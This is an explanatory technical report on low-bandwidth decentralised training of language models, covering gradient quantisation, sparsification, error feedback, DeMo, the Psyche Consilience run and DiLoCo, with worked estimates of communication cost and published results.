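# Low-bandwidth methods for decentralised AI training, and whether volunteers could reach frontier scale

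## Why training a model needs so much communication

A large language model generates text by predicting which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training a model that large takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers normally put in one data centre and connect with very fast links. In decentralised training, many independent owners of chips instead train one model together over the ordinary internet. A handful of companies have trained models with billions of parameters this way, though with far less computation than the leading models use.

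The main technical obstacle to decentralised training is the volume of data that the machines must exchange, and researchers have developed low-bandwidth methods to reduce it. If these methods worked at the largest scale, people without a data centre might build models that only a few companies can build today. This would also create a problem for regulators, because many proposals for monitoring AI assume that the largest training runs happen in big facilities that are easy to track, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Many of the estimates below come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development.

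### One training step

Training repeats one operation, the training step, tens or hundreds of thousands of times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu et al., 2026) divides the step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a stretch of text and predicts the next token at every position. The loss measures how far these predictions are from the actual text. The backward pass then computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. A chip has room for only a little text at a time, so it repeats both passes on many portions and adds up their gradients. Once it has covered the whole batch (all the text assigned to that step), a rule called the optimiser uses the combined gradient to change every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The next step starts from the updated parameters.

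Batches are large, typically one to ten million tokens. Avesani and colleagues put Dante's *Divine Comedy* at about 125,000 tokens, so a single batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would hold some 26 copies of it. A single chip processes batches this large slowly. On one data-centre GPU, they trained a small model of about 128 million parameters at roughly 105,000 tokens per second. By their rough scaling, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, still small by current standards, would need more than three years on that GPU to process a trillion tokens.

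Many chips therefore have to share the work, and the simplest way to share it is data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes a different part of the batch. With eight GPUs and a batch of 524,288 tokens, each GPU computes a gradient from its own 65,536 tokens. The eight gradients differ because the texts differ. If each replica applied its own gradient, the eight models would differ slightly after one step and drift further apart with every later step. To prevent this, the replicas average their gradients and all apply the same average. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. The replicas have to average at every step, because the next gradient must be computed from the updated weights.

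Under this arrangement, a step ends only when the slowest machine has finished, and one failed machine stalls the rest. Interruptions can be frequent even when a single company owns and maintains the hardware. Meta's Llama 3 405B run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a system for training over the internet.

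### What one synchronisation costs

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so each synchronisation involves an object about as big as the model. The standard method is an all-reduce, which adds up every machine's gradient and gives every machine the total. In the ring version, the machines form a circle and cut the gradient into as many pieces as there are machines. Each machine passes pieces to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes them on, until every machine holds one finished piece of the sum. The finished pieces then travel around the circle so that every machine ends up with all of them. With N machines, each one sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradient and receives the same amount, as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) sets out. That is one gradient for two machines, 1.75 for eight, and nearly two for large groups. Changing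 the order of sending would not help much, because the ring already makes optimal use of bandwidth, according to a 2009 proof cited in the survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020).

This gives a simple estimate for the time that one synchronisation takes:

**time ≈ 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth**

Bandwidth here means the speed of the slowest link in its slower direction, which for a home connection is usually the upload. Data-centre links carry hundreds of gigabits per second, with delays of a few microseconds. Avraham and colleagues assume hundreds of megabits per second between machines on the internet, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Home connections are often slower, and Epoch AI estimates a typical consumer upload speed of about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, synchronising a model of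 about 600 million parameters takes ten minutes if each number is sent in 32 bits.

Epoch AI also gives a large example based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. One synchronisation takes 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits per second, or a little over eight days. Training used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. Synchronising after every update would therefore take roughly 5,000 years in total.

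This estimate covers data transfer but not computation, and it depends on the unusually large batch. With batches of ten million tokens, the same run would need about 1.5 million updates, and the transfers would take over 30,000 years. Even with the larger batch, home uploads ten times faster would still leave 500 years of transfers. At 400 gigabits per second, the same formula gives 107 seconds per synchronisation. Data centres are considerably faster than this because they spread each replica over many chips, each with its own link and its own part of the gradient to send.

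Nobody proposes to train a large model over home connections in this naive way. The formula shows where savings could come from, and there are five main approaches:

- Replicas can synchronise less often, taking many local steps in between, which is the idea behind DiLoCo.
- Quantisation sends each number with fewer bits.
- Sparsification sends only some entries of an update, usually the largest.
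- Machines can overlap sending with computing, so that the chips keep working while data is in transit.
- Participants can split the model among themselves, so that no one has to send an update for all of it.

Cutting the DeepSeek example from 5,000 years of transfers to three months would mean reducing traffic by a factor of about 20,000. No single method comes close, but the savings multiply when methods are combined. Synchronising every 500 steps and sending 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce traffic by a factor of 4,000, leaving about sixteen months of transfers. However, most of these methods change the training process itself. Replicas that synchronise rarely drift apart, and compressed updates are less accurate, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation. How much less has to be determined largely by experiment.

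### The memory limit

Data parallelism also requires every participant to have enough memory for a whole replica of the model, however much bandwidth is available. A replica in training takes up far more memory than a finished model, because the machine must also store the gradient and the optimiser's records. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares.

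Published counts of the memory needed for training range from 12 to 20 bytes per parameter, depending on what the developer keeps in full precision. *MegaTrain* (2026) gives a minimum of 12: two for the weight, two for the gradient and eight for the averages kept by the Adam optimiser. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 because it includes a more precise four-byte copy of each weight, to which the optimiser applies its small changes. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) counts 20 because it also includes a four-byte copy of the gradient. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the three counts give totals of 840, 1,120 and 1,400 gigabytes.

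| Bytes per parameter | Memory for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 12 | 840 GB |
| 16 | 1,120 GB |
| 20 | 1,400 GB |

These totals exclude the activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter replica alone take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and a good graphics card for a home computer has 24 GB of memory. Even at the lowest count, the full replica would fill 35 such cards, and a single card could hold a model of about two billion parameters at most.

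A GPU can partly get around this limit by keeping most of the data in the computer's ordinary memory and fetching what it needs, and *MegaTrain* presents a method for training models of over 100 billion parameters on one GPU. But the computer still has to store the 840 GB, and few home computers have close to that much memory of any kind. A single GPU would also take an extremely long time to process the training data.

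The other answer is pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers among machines. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so eight machines could hold twelve each. Each machine runs its layers and sends the activations to the next, and the backward pass then returns along the same route. The operator splits the batch into small portions and feeds them in one after another so that the later machines don't sit idle. Each machine needs memory only for its own layers, but data has to cross the network for every portion of text rather than once per step. For the 8.6-billion-parameter model in *Agora*, a single sequence of 4,096 tokens produces about 671 megabits of activations at each boundary between machines. A connection of 200 megabits per second needs more than three seconds to carry that, and the backward pass sends back a similar amount. One batch in that run had 2,048 sequences, so this traffic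 needs compression of its own.

Data centres combine these techniques. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which trained on 4,096 GPUs as 64 replicas of 64 GPUs each. Within each replica, the developers split the layers into eight groups and divided the arithmetic of each group among eight GPUs. Dividing the arithmetic in this way, called tensor parallelism, requires the GPUs to exchange data after every one or two matrix multiplications, so in practice developers use it only over the fastest links available. Avraham and colleagues leave it out and rely on data and pipeline parallelism, because those are the two forms that can be made to work over the internet.

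### Three settings that are easy to confuse

Writers apply the word "decentralised" to several quite different arrangements, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

In multi-site training, one company trains one model across several of its own data centres, mainly because ten one-gigawatt sites are easier to supply with electricity than one ten-gigawatt site. Epoch AI describes Microsoft and Google as building large centres with this in mind. The company can lay dedicated fibre between its sites, choose uniform hardware and trust every machine. Low-bandwidth methods are useful here too, but success in this setting is weak evidence about what strangers could do over home connections.

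A different arrangement pools data-centre-class servers that belong to independent owners and communicate over the internet. Each node (one participant's machine or group of machines) can contain several powerful chips with fast links among them, so only the traffic between nodes is slow. Such a node can hold a full replica of a fairly large model. For example, a replica of Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 takes 160 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which is far beyond a home graphics card but manageable for a server.

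Volunteer training, on machines that individuals own and for little or no pay, is the hardest case because it combines slow uploads, small memories and participants who may leave at any time. The *Agora* run is better evidence for training on consumer-type chips than for training in people's homes, because some of its machines were probably rented or professional ones. Of the 330 nodes that outside contributors brought, 55% had one of two consumer cards, the RTX 4090 or 5090. But 22% had the L40S, a data-centre model, and the median node had 504 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 703 megabits per second, which few home computers have.

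### What counts as frontier scale

The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each parameter and token, the forward pass takes two operations (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass takes about four. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, therefore used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

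Frontier scale means the training compute of the largest known runs. Epoch AI estimates that training used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 (2023) and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B (2024). xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26, in February 2025. The largest known run is Grok 4, also from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

These figures are estimates, some of them rough, because many developers do not publish the size of their models or training data. Where Epoch AI has to infer compute from a model's benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some developers may well have done larger runs than Grok 4 without publishing enough information for an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, and on that trend a leading run in late 2026 would use several times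 as much as Grok 4. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the top of that range is roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

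## Gradient quantisation and sparsification

Quantisation and sparsification shrink the update that each replica sends, but the replicas still synchronise at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism. Researchers developed these methods largely to speed up training inside data centres. *LoCo* (Xie, Lin et al., 2024) reports that even there, communication can take more than half of the total training time.

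### Sending fewer bits per number

Computers normally store each entry of a gradient in 32 or 16 bits. Quantisation replaces each entry with one of a small set of values. Eight bits allow 256 values, four bits allow 16, and one bit allows two, enough for a plus or minus sign. Xie and colleagues use a simple scheme that multiplies each entry by a fixed scale and rounds the result to the nearest integer in the available range, which is −8 to 7 for four bits. The receiver divides by the same scale to recover an approximation of the original entry.

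One scale used in the experiments is 2^19, or 524,288. Multiplying an entry of 0.00001 by this scale gives 5.24, which rounds to 5, and the receiver divides by the scale to recover about 0.0000095. An entry of 0.0000005 rounds to zero. An entry of 0.0001 becomes about 52, which is capped at the maximum of 7, so the receiver recovers only about 0.000013. A badly chosen scale therefore either rounds small entries to zero or caps large ones.

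Quantisation that gives every entry at least one bit can reduce traffic by at most a factor of 32 for 32-bit gradients, or 16 for 16-bit gradients. In the DeepSeek-V3 example above, 1-bit gradients would cut the transfers from about 5,000 years to about 156. Developers have mostly been more cautious, with INTELLECT-1, for instance, using 8-bit updates.

The saving is often smaller in practice, partly because the sum of low-bit numbers may need more bits. Two signed 4-bit entries of 6, for example, add up to 12, which does not fit in four bits. In an all-reduce that adds as it goes, each machine would have to decompress the numbers, add its own and compress the result again, losing accuracy each time. Xie and colleagues avoid this by sending each compressed piece directly to the machine responsible for that part of the gradient, which averages all the copies at high precision. That machine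 then updates its part of the weights and sends them to the others, still in 16 bits. Total traffic per parameter therefore falls from 32 bits (16 for the gradient and 16 for the weight) to 20, although the gradient itself is four times smaller.

### Sending fewer numbers

Sparsification can cut traffic by more than a factor of 32 by leaving out most gradient entries. The usual version, top-k, sends the k entries with the largest absolute values and treats the rest as zero. Each entry must be sent with its position, which takes 34 bits in a model with 10 billion parameters, in addition to the 32 bits for its value. Sending 1% of the entries therefore cuts traffic by a factor of about 48 rather than 100.

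Quantising the values in a sparsified gradient doesn't help much, because their positions take the same number of bits as before. With 1-bit values, each entry would still take 35 bits, 34 of them for its position. The total saving would be about 91-fold, not the 3,200-fold obtained by multiplying the savings from sparsification (100-fold) and quantisation (32-fold).

Developers can use fewer bits to send each position by dividing the update into small chunks and choosing the largest entries within each one. In a chunk of 4,096 entries, a position takes 12 bits. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used chunks of this size and sent 64 values from each at 2 bits apiece, so the positions still took six times as much space as the values. They calculate that an ideal encoding would need about 7.36 bits per position, but they found that encodings close to this limit added significant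 overhead.

Another drawback is that sparsification reduces downloads less than uploads. Replicas generally choose different positions, so the sum of many sparse updates is no longer sparse. The usual solution is for every replica to download every other replica's update, so downloads grow with the number of participants. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a limitation of all top-k methods. In one of its examples with eight replicas, a setting that cuts uploads by a factor of 128 cuts downloads by a factor of only 16. With 128 replicas, the same setting would not reduce downloads.

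### Error feedback

Both methods discard information at every step. With top-k this can do lasting damage, because an entry that is always moderately large but never among the largest would never be sent, so its parameter would never change. Error feedback addresses this by having each replica store whatever compression left out and add it to its next update before compressing again.

Suppose that a replica has six parameters and can send two entries per round:

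| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: gradient | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Round 1: sent | 0.9 | | | | −0.7 | |
| Round 1: stored | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Round 2: gradient | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Round 2: gradient plus stored part | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Round 2: sent | | | 0.8 | | | 0.6 |
| Round 2: stored | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

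Without error feedback, the replica would send entries 1 and 5 in both rounds and never send entry 3. With error feedback, it adds the 0.4 left over from the first round to the 0.4 from the second and sends 0.8. Error feedback also lets the two small values in entry 4 cancel out, leaving nothing to send. After two rounds, everything the replica has sent plus everything it still stores equals the sum of its two gradients.

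The same procedure works for quantisation, where the stored part is the rounding error. Suppose a replica can send only whole numbers and an entry is 0.3 in every round. In the first round, the replica sends 0 and stores 0.3. In the second, it adds the stored 0.3 to the new 0.3, sends 1 and stores −0.4.

Error feedback has two drawbacks. The stored information arrives late, after the weights used to compute it have changed. Storing it also takes memory for one number per parameter. At 16 bits each, that adds 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, on top of the 840 GB or more that training already requires.

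### From 1-bit SGD to 4-bit training

Xie and colleagues credit Seide and colleagues with introducing error feedback in 2014, in 1-bit stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the basic optimiser, which moves each parameter against its gradient. Seide's team showed that speech-recognition networks could be trained with one bit per gradient entry if the errors were added back later. However, Peng and colleagues point out that plain SGD performs poorly on language models, so the method did not carry over to them directly.

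*Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin et al., 2018) sparsifies the gradient by sending only its largest entries. Peng and colleagues list it among the methods that often harm performance because each update changes only a small fraction of the parameters. The amount each worker must download also grows as more workers join.

1-bit Adam (2021) extended the 1-bit approach to Adam by compressing the optimiser's running averages instead of the gradient. When comparing methods, Xie and colleagues count the first 10% of its steps as a full-precision warm-up. With that warm-up, total traffic can fall by at most a factor of ten, however small the later messages are. 1-bit Adam also fits badly with the standard way of training large models in data centres, which splits the optimiser's state among many GPUs.

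It is unclear whether 1-bit training works for large models. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 (trained the finished model a little further), they ran 1-bit Adam and a related method, 0/1 Adam, with 4-bit gradients because they had found the 1-bit versions "very unstable" on models with billions of parameters. This is not strong evidence on its own, since they were explaining their choice of baselines and had developed a rival method. But Epoch AI also wrote in December 2025 that 1-bit updates had yet to be proven at scale.

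LoCo, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, settles for four bits and changes how error feedback works. The ordinary version stores only the latest error, which can jump abruptly from one step to the next because rounding is abrupt. LoCo stores a moving average:

**new stored error = (1 − β) × old stored error + β × latest error**

where β is a number between 0 and 1. LoCo keeps this average in 8 bits to save memory. It also clears the store every 512 or 1,024 steps, because old errors become a poor guide as the model changes.

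The most informative tests involved training models from scratch. Xie and colleagues trained small mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and compared 4-bit LoCo with 16-bit Adam. The differences in loss were negligible. A model with 0.5 billion total parameters reached 2.636 with LoCo and 2.635 with Adam after 10 billion tokens, and 2.475 with LoCo and 2.477 with Adam after 30 billion. A model with 2 billion total parameters reached 2.102 with LoCo and 2.105 with Adam after 300 billion tokens. The team also got similar results when training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, but they used only 5 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so this test is weak evidence of how a full-length run would go.

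The results were equally close in fine-tuning, where LLaMA2 7B averaged 39.70% across a set of benchmarks with LoCo and 39.75% with ordinary Adam. Error feedback seems to have contributed little in this setting. Mixtral, a larger mixture-of-experts model, averaged 67.4% without error feedback, 67.5% with the ordinary version and between 67.9% and 68.1% with all of LoCo's changes. This may be because compressing gradients to four bits does little harm in a short round of fine-tuning. For training from scratch, Xie and colleagues report that ordinary error feedback, adapted to the same way of dividing up the model, could fail altogether.

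LoCo made training between 14% and 42% faster in the paper's main speed tests. The smallest gain came with a 7-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, and the largest with a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs in a cluster with slower links. The benefit grows as communication becomes a bigger bottleneck. But all of these tests ran on data-centre networks, and LoCo's fourfold reduction in gradient size is far too small for home connections.

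Combining quantisation and sparsification compresses gradients further. Epoch AI cites CocktailSGD, which used both to fine-tune models with up to 20 billion parameters.

### DeMo

The best-developed method in this family is DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum Optimization, which the AI company Nous Research introduced with academic collaborators in 2024. Its main idea is to compress the momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients that many optimisers use to smooth their updates. As Peng and colleagues describe it, each training step works as follows:

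1. Each replica computes a gradient from its own text and adds it to its own momentum. The replicas never synchronise their full momentum, so these records drift apart.
2. The replica cuts the momentum into chunks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform to each one. This transform, which JPEG image compression also uses, rewrites the 4,096 numbers as a mixture of 4,096 wave patterns.
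3. For each chunk, the replica sends the k patterns with the largest amplitudes. Each one consists of a position and an amplitude.
4. The replica subtracts all or part of what it has sent from its own momentum. The remainder stays there and can go out in a later step.
5. Every replica gathers the patterns from all the others, averages them, reverses the transform and updates the weights. In the main version, only the sign of each resulting entry counts, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount.

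Because of step 4, the momentum also serves as the error-feedback store, so DeMo needs no separate one. The main version also omits Adam's second running average, so it uses less memory than Adam.

The transform addresses a weakness of earlier sparsification methods by letting two wave patterns change all 4,096 parameters in a chunk, where two raw entries would change only two. Peng and colleagues found that the transform improved the training of a 300-million-parameter model. Random patterns did about as well as waves, which suggests that the benefit comes from spreading each update over many parameters, and that momentum need not resemble a smooth image for the method to work. Without subtraction, replicas kept sending the same components and training suffered, but subtracting a fifth of what they had sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

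For the main tests, the team trained models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using 64 data-centre GPUs. They compared DeMo with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on three multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school science. The results for the larger model were:

| Method | Sent per GPU per step | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
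| AdamW | 2,416.6 MB | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| DeMo, k = 16 | 55.2 MB | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| DeMo, k = 8 | 27.6 MB | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 6.9 MB | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3.4 MB | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

In these rows, DeMo with k = 2 or more matched or beat AdamW on all three benchmarks while sending far less data. The headline 85-fold reduction comes from the smaller model with k = 8. Sending 8 of every 4,096 components might have reduced the data 512-fold, but each component took about 12 bytes to send, including its position, compared with 2 bytes for each entry of the AdamW gradient.

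The claim that DeMo loses nothing calls for caution. For the long runs, Peng and colleagues used recommended learning rates for AdamW because a full search would have taken too much compute. When they tuned AdamW extensively in a shorter test on the 300-million-parameter model, DeMo did worse than AdamW for the same number of updates. DeMo did better than DiLoCo, which synchronises rarely, at similar compression with eight replicas. It also did slightly better than PowerSGD, which compresses gradients into smaller matrices that approximate them.

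The paper also offers a proof that DeMo converges, but it gives limited reassurance because the stated convergence rate requires a momentum coefficient that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The experiments used 0.999, which kept almost all of the existing momentum at each step, so the case for DeMo rests on the experimental results.

Peng and colleagues designed DeMo mainly for a small number of data centres connected over the internet. With k = 16, each GPU in the larger test sent about 44 times less data than with AdamW, so in a group of 44, the contributions each participant downloads would add up to roughly one full 16-bit gradient. A central server could limit these downloads by adding up the contributions and broadcasting only the sign of each parameter's update, at one bit per parameter, but it would have to handle the whole group's traffic.

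### The Psyche Consilience run

Nous Research built a family of optimisers called DisTrO on top of DeMo, and a network called Psyche that uses them to train models over the internet. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* mentions a first public test in 2024 with a 15-billion-parameter model. The next and largest run was for Consilience, a dense model with 40 billion parameters. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* set out a plan to train it on 20 trillion tokens, mostly general web text with some computer code.

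Psyche made two changes to DeMo. Nodes can begin the next step while updates from the previous one are still in transit, and they can optionally send only the sign and position of each wave pattern, without its amplitude. Nous Research reports that omitting the amplitudes made updates more than three times smaller, and that the amplitudes carried practically no additional useful information. If that holds up in long runs, it would be an exception to the poor record of 1-bit methods, though the setting differs because DeMo sends only the strongest wave patterns.

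The published results for Consilience are weak. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that they list as trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing would give about 25%. INTELLECT-1, with a quarter of the parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, scored 32.7%. Consilience also scored lower on the other six benchmarks in the comparison, although by the usual formula it had used almost five times as much computation (about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP against 6 × 10^22).

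Lidin and colleagues work for or with Covenant AI, which also trains models over the internet and had an interest in the comparison. They describe the Consilience effort as ongoing, so the checkpoint was not meant to be a finished model. It had been trained on only 6% of the planned tokens and had not gone through annealing, a final phase on selected data that tends to raise benchmark scores. Nous Research had said in advance that it would release the model without annealing it first, and that it chose the data for breadth rather than benchmark performance.

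These points explain part of the gap, but it's hard to say how much. Consilience did learn a good deal about ordinary language, scoring 76.1% on PIQA and 63.7% on HellaSwag. We can't tell from these scores whether DeMo's compression, the data or the training schedule held the model back. That would take a comparison with a model trained on the same data with an ordinary optimiser. The run is good evidence that DeMo can keep a 40-billion-parameter model training over the internet for more than a trillion tokens, but much weaker evidence that the resulting model is as good as one trained in a data centre.

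The run also seems to have stopped well short of its target. In an undated post, *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research treats Consilience as a completed proof that the approach works and says it is moving "from provability to performance". Its next steps were to compare mixtures of training data and to train its Hermes 4 model from an existing 36-billion-parameter model by ByteDance. The Psyche Foundation's list of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, fits this account. The checkpoint that the Covenant team tested was last updated in August 2025, and the models uploaded later all have 4 billion parameters.

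### The cost of synchronising at every step

DeMo shortens the upload time in the DeepSeek-V3 example considerably, but not to a practical length. With k = 8 and 12 bytes per component, a replica with 671 billion parameters would upload about 16 GB per step. At 60 megabits per second, that takes 35 minutes, and 235,000 steps would take around 16 years. Sending only signs might reduce this to about five years. Neither figure includes downloading the other replicas' updates, which could take much longer in a large group. Synchronising less often can reduce the total further, and *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) combines DeMo with DiLoCo to do this.

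Smaller messages also don't reduce latency, the delay before data arrives. In a ring all-reduce with 100 machines, data makes 198 hops in sequence. If each hop takes a tenth of a second, synchronisation takes about 20 seconds even when the messages are tiny. Gathering updates directly from the other replicas, as DeMo does, avoids most of these hops but causes the growing downloads described above.

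Psyche hides some of the remaining delay by having each node apply the updates from step 0 only at step 2, which leaves time for them to arrive while the node continues training. Nous Research argues that latency should in theory stop being a bottleneck as models grow, because the size of the updates grows more slowly than the model. But in the original DeMo tests at k = 8, the larger model had 3.7 times as many parameters as the smaller one and sent 3.7 times as much data. Updates would grow more slowly than the model only if developers could send a smaller share of the components in larger models.

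Slow and unreliable machines are a further problem. Psyche handles machines that fail outright by removing nodes that stop responding, giving their data to others, and pausing training if too few remain. Overlap gives a slow node some extra time on each step, but the node still has to keep up with the group on average. A machine that takes twice as long as the others would have to receive less work, leave the run or hold everyone else back at every step.

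## DiLoCo and its first run across the internet

DeMo makes each message much smaller, but its replicas still send one at every step. In DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, each replica trains alone for up to hundreds of steps before communicating with the others. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *DiLoCo* (2023) for "islands" of chips, with fast links inside each island and slow ones between them.

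### The algorithm

DiLoCo uses two optimisers. The inner optimiser, AdamW, updates each replica's own weights at every step, with no communication. The outer optimiser updates a shared set of weights whenever the replicas synchronise. One round works as follows:

1. Every replica copies the shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica trains on its own share of the data for H inner steps. Replica i ends up with the weights θᵢ.
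3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients, usually with an all-reduce.
5. The outer optimiser uses this average to update θ, and the next round begins.

*SNOO* (2025), a paper on this kind of outer optimiser, gives formulas for the last two steps. With k replicas, they are:

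**Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k**

**b ← μb + Δ**

**θ ← θ − η(μb + Δ)**

Here b is a running record of past pseudo-gradients that starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over from one round to the next. The outer learning rate, η, sets the step size. This rule is called Nesterov momentum, and Douillard and colleagues used η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and four replicas end their first round with 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. The pseudo-gradients are 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and their average is 0.02. Plain averaging would move the weight to 0.98. DiLoCo moves it by 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.02), or about 0.027, to 0.973. If the average is 0.02 again in the second round, the built-up momentum increases the step to 0.038. If the average stayed at 0.02 for many rounds, the step would grow to 0.14, seven times the average.

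Each replica keeps its own running averages for AdamW. Douillard and colleagues also tried synchronising these, which tripled the data sent without significantly improving the results.

A pseudo-gradient has as many entries as an ordinary gradient, so the whole saving comes from sending it less often. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, synchronising every 500 steps would cut the transfer time over home connections from about 5,000 years to about ten. Sending 8 bits per entry instead of 32 would cut it further, to about two and a half years.

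### Origins in federated learning

Most of this procedure comes from earlier work. In local SGD, each machine takes several SGD steps alone, and the machines then average their weights. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) cites a version from 1993 and notes that researchers have reinvented the idea repeatedly. Another version is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2017 for training on mobile phones without collecting users' private data.

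Later work on federated learning replaced the averaging step with an outer optimiser. One such method, FedMom, already used Nesterov momentum, but its developers tested it on a one-layer network with two replicas that synchronised every 20 steps. Douillard and colleagues applied the idea to transformers, the type of network used in current language models. They switched the inner optimiser from SGD to AdamW and took far more steps between synchronisations.

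There was some reason to doubt this would work. In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues had concluded from experiments with image classifiers that local SGD had trouble at scale, including with 16 or more replicas.

### Why plain averaging falls short

With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step would replace the shared weights with the average of the replicas' weights. Douillard and colleagues found that an outer optimiser without momentum performed poorly. Adam also performed poorly as the outer optimiser and was particularly unstable.

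Plain averaging probably takes steps that are too short. Part of a replica's movement during a round reflects what all the replicas are learning, and part reflects the particular text it processed. Averaging cancels much of the second part, so the remaining direction is more reliable and the outer optimiser can move further along it.

Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) analyse this mathematically in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*. They find that an outer learning rate above 1 can help when random noise is small compared with the progress still to be made. When noise dominates, as it may towards the end of training, a rate below 1 can be better. A high outer rate can also make up for an inner learning rate that is too low, but not one that is too high.

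Momentum makes DiLoCo's effective outer learning rate much higher than its nominal rate of 0.7. Khaled and colleagues show that the effective rate is η ÷ (1 − μ), where η is the nominal rate and μ is the momentum coefficient. For DiLoCo, this is 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 7, the same factor as in the example above.

They also prove that Nesterov momentum speeds up convergence. Without noise, their upper limit on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of rounds, so ten times as many rounds cuts it 100-fold. With plain averaging, the limit is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so the same increase cuts it only tenfold.

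These proofs assume a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), replicas that all train on the same kind of data, and plain gradient descent as the inner optimiser. Language models trained with AdamW don't meet these conditions. Charles and colleagues add that a pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the outer step lacks a complete theoretical basis. The experimental evidence is stronger. Khaled and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, and Nesterov momentum consistently beat plain averaging.

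### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. For the main experiment, they first trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas then started from this checkpoint and trained for another 64,000 steps each, in 128 rounds of 500.

The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is hesitating between at each position, so lower is better. They compared DiLoCo with several ways of continuing from the same checkpoint without it:

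| Method | Computation and data | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Synchronous training, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| Ordinary training, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The replicas exchanged updates 128 times instead of 64,000, which accounts for the claimed 500-fold saving. DiLoCo also reached a lower perplexity than synchronous training with the same amount of computation and time. However, ordinary training with eight times as many steps did better still, so DiLoCo did not use its computation as efficiently as possible. Douillard and colleagues attribute this to the outer updates, whose batch size is in effect too large.

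Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The team chose 500 steps as a compromise.

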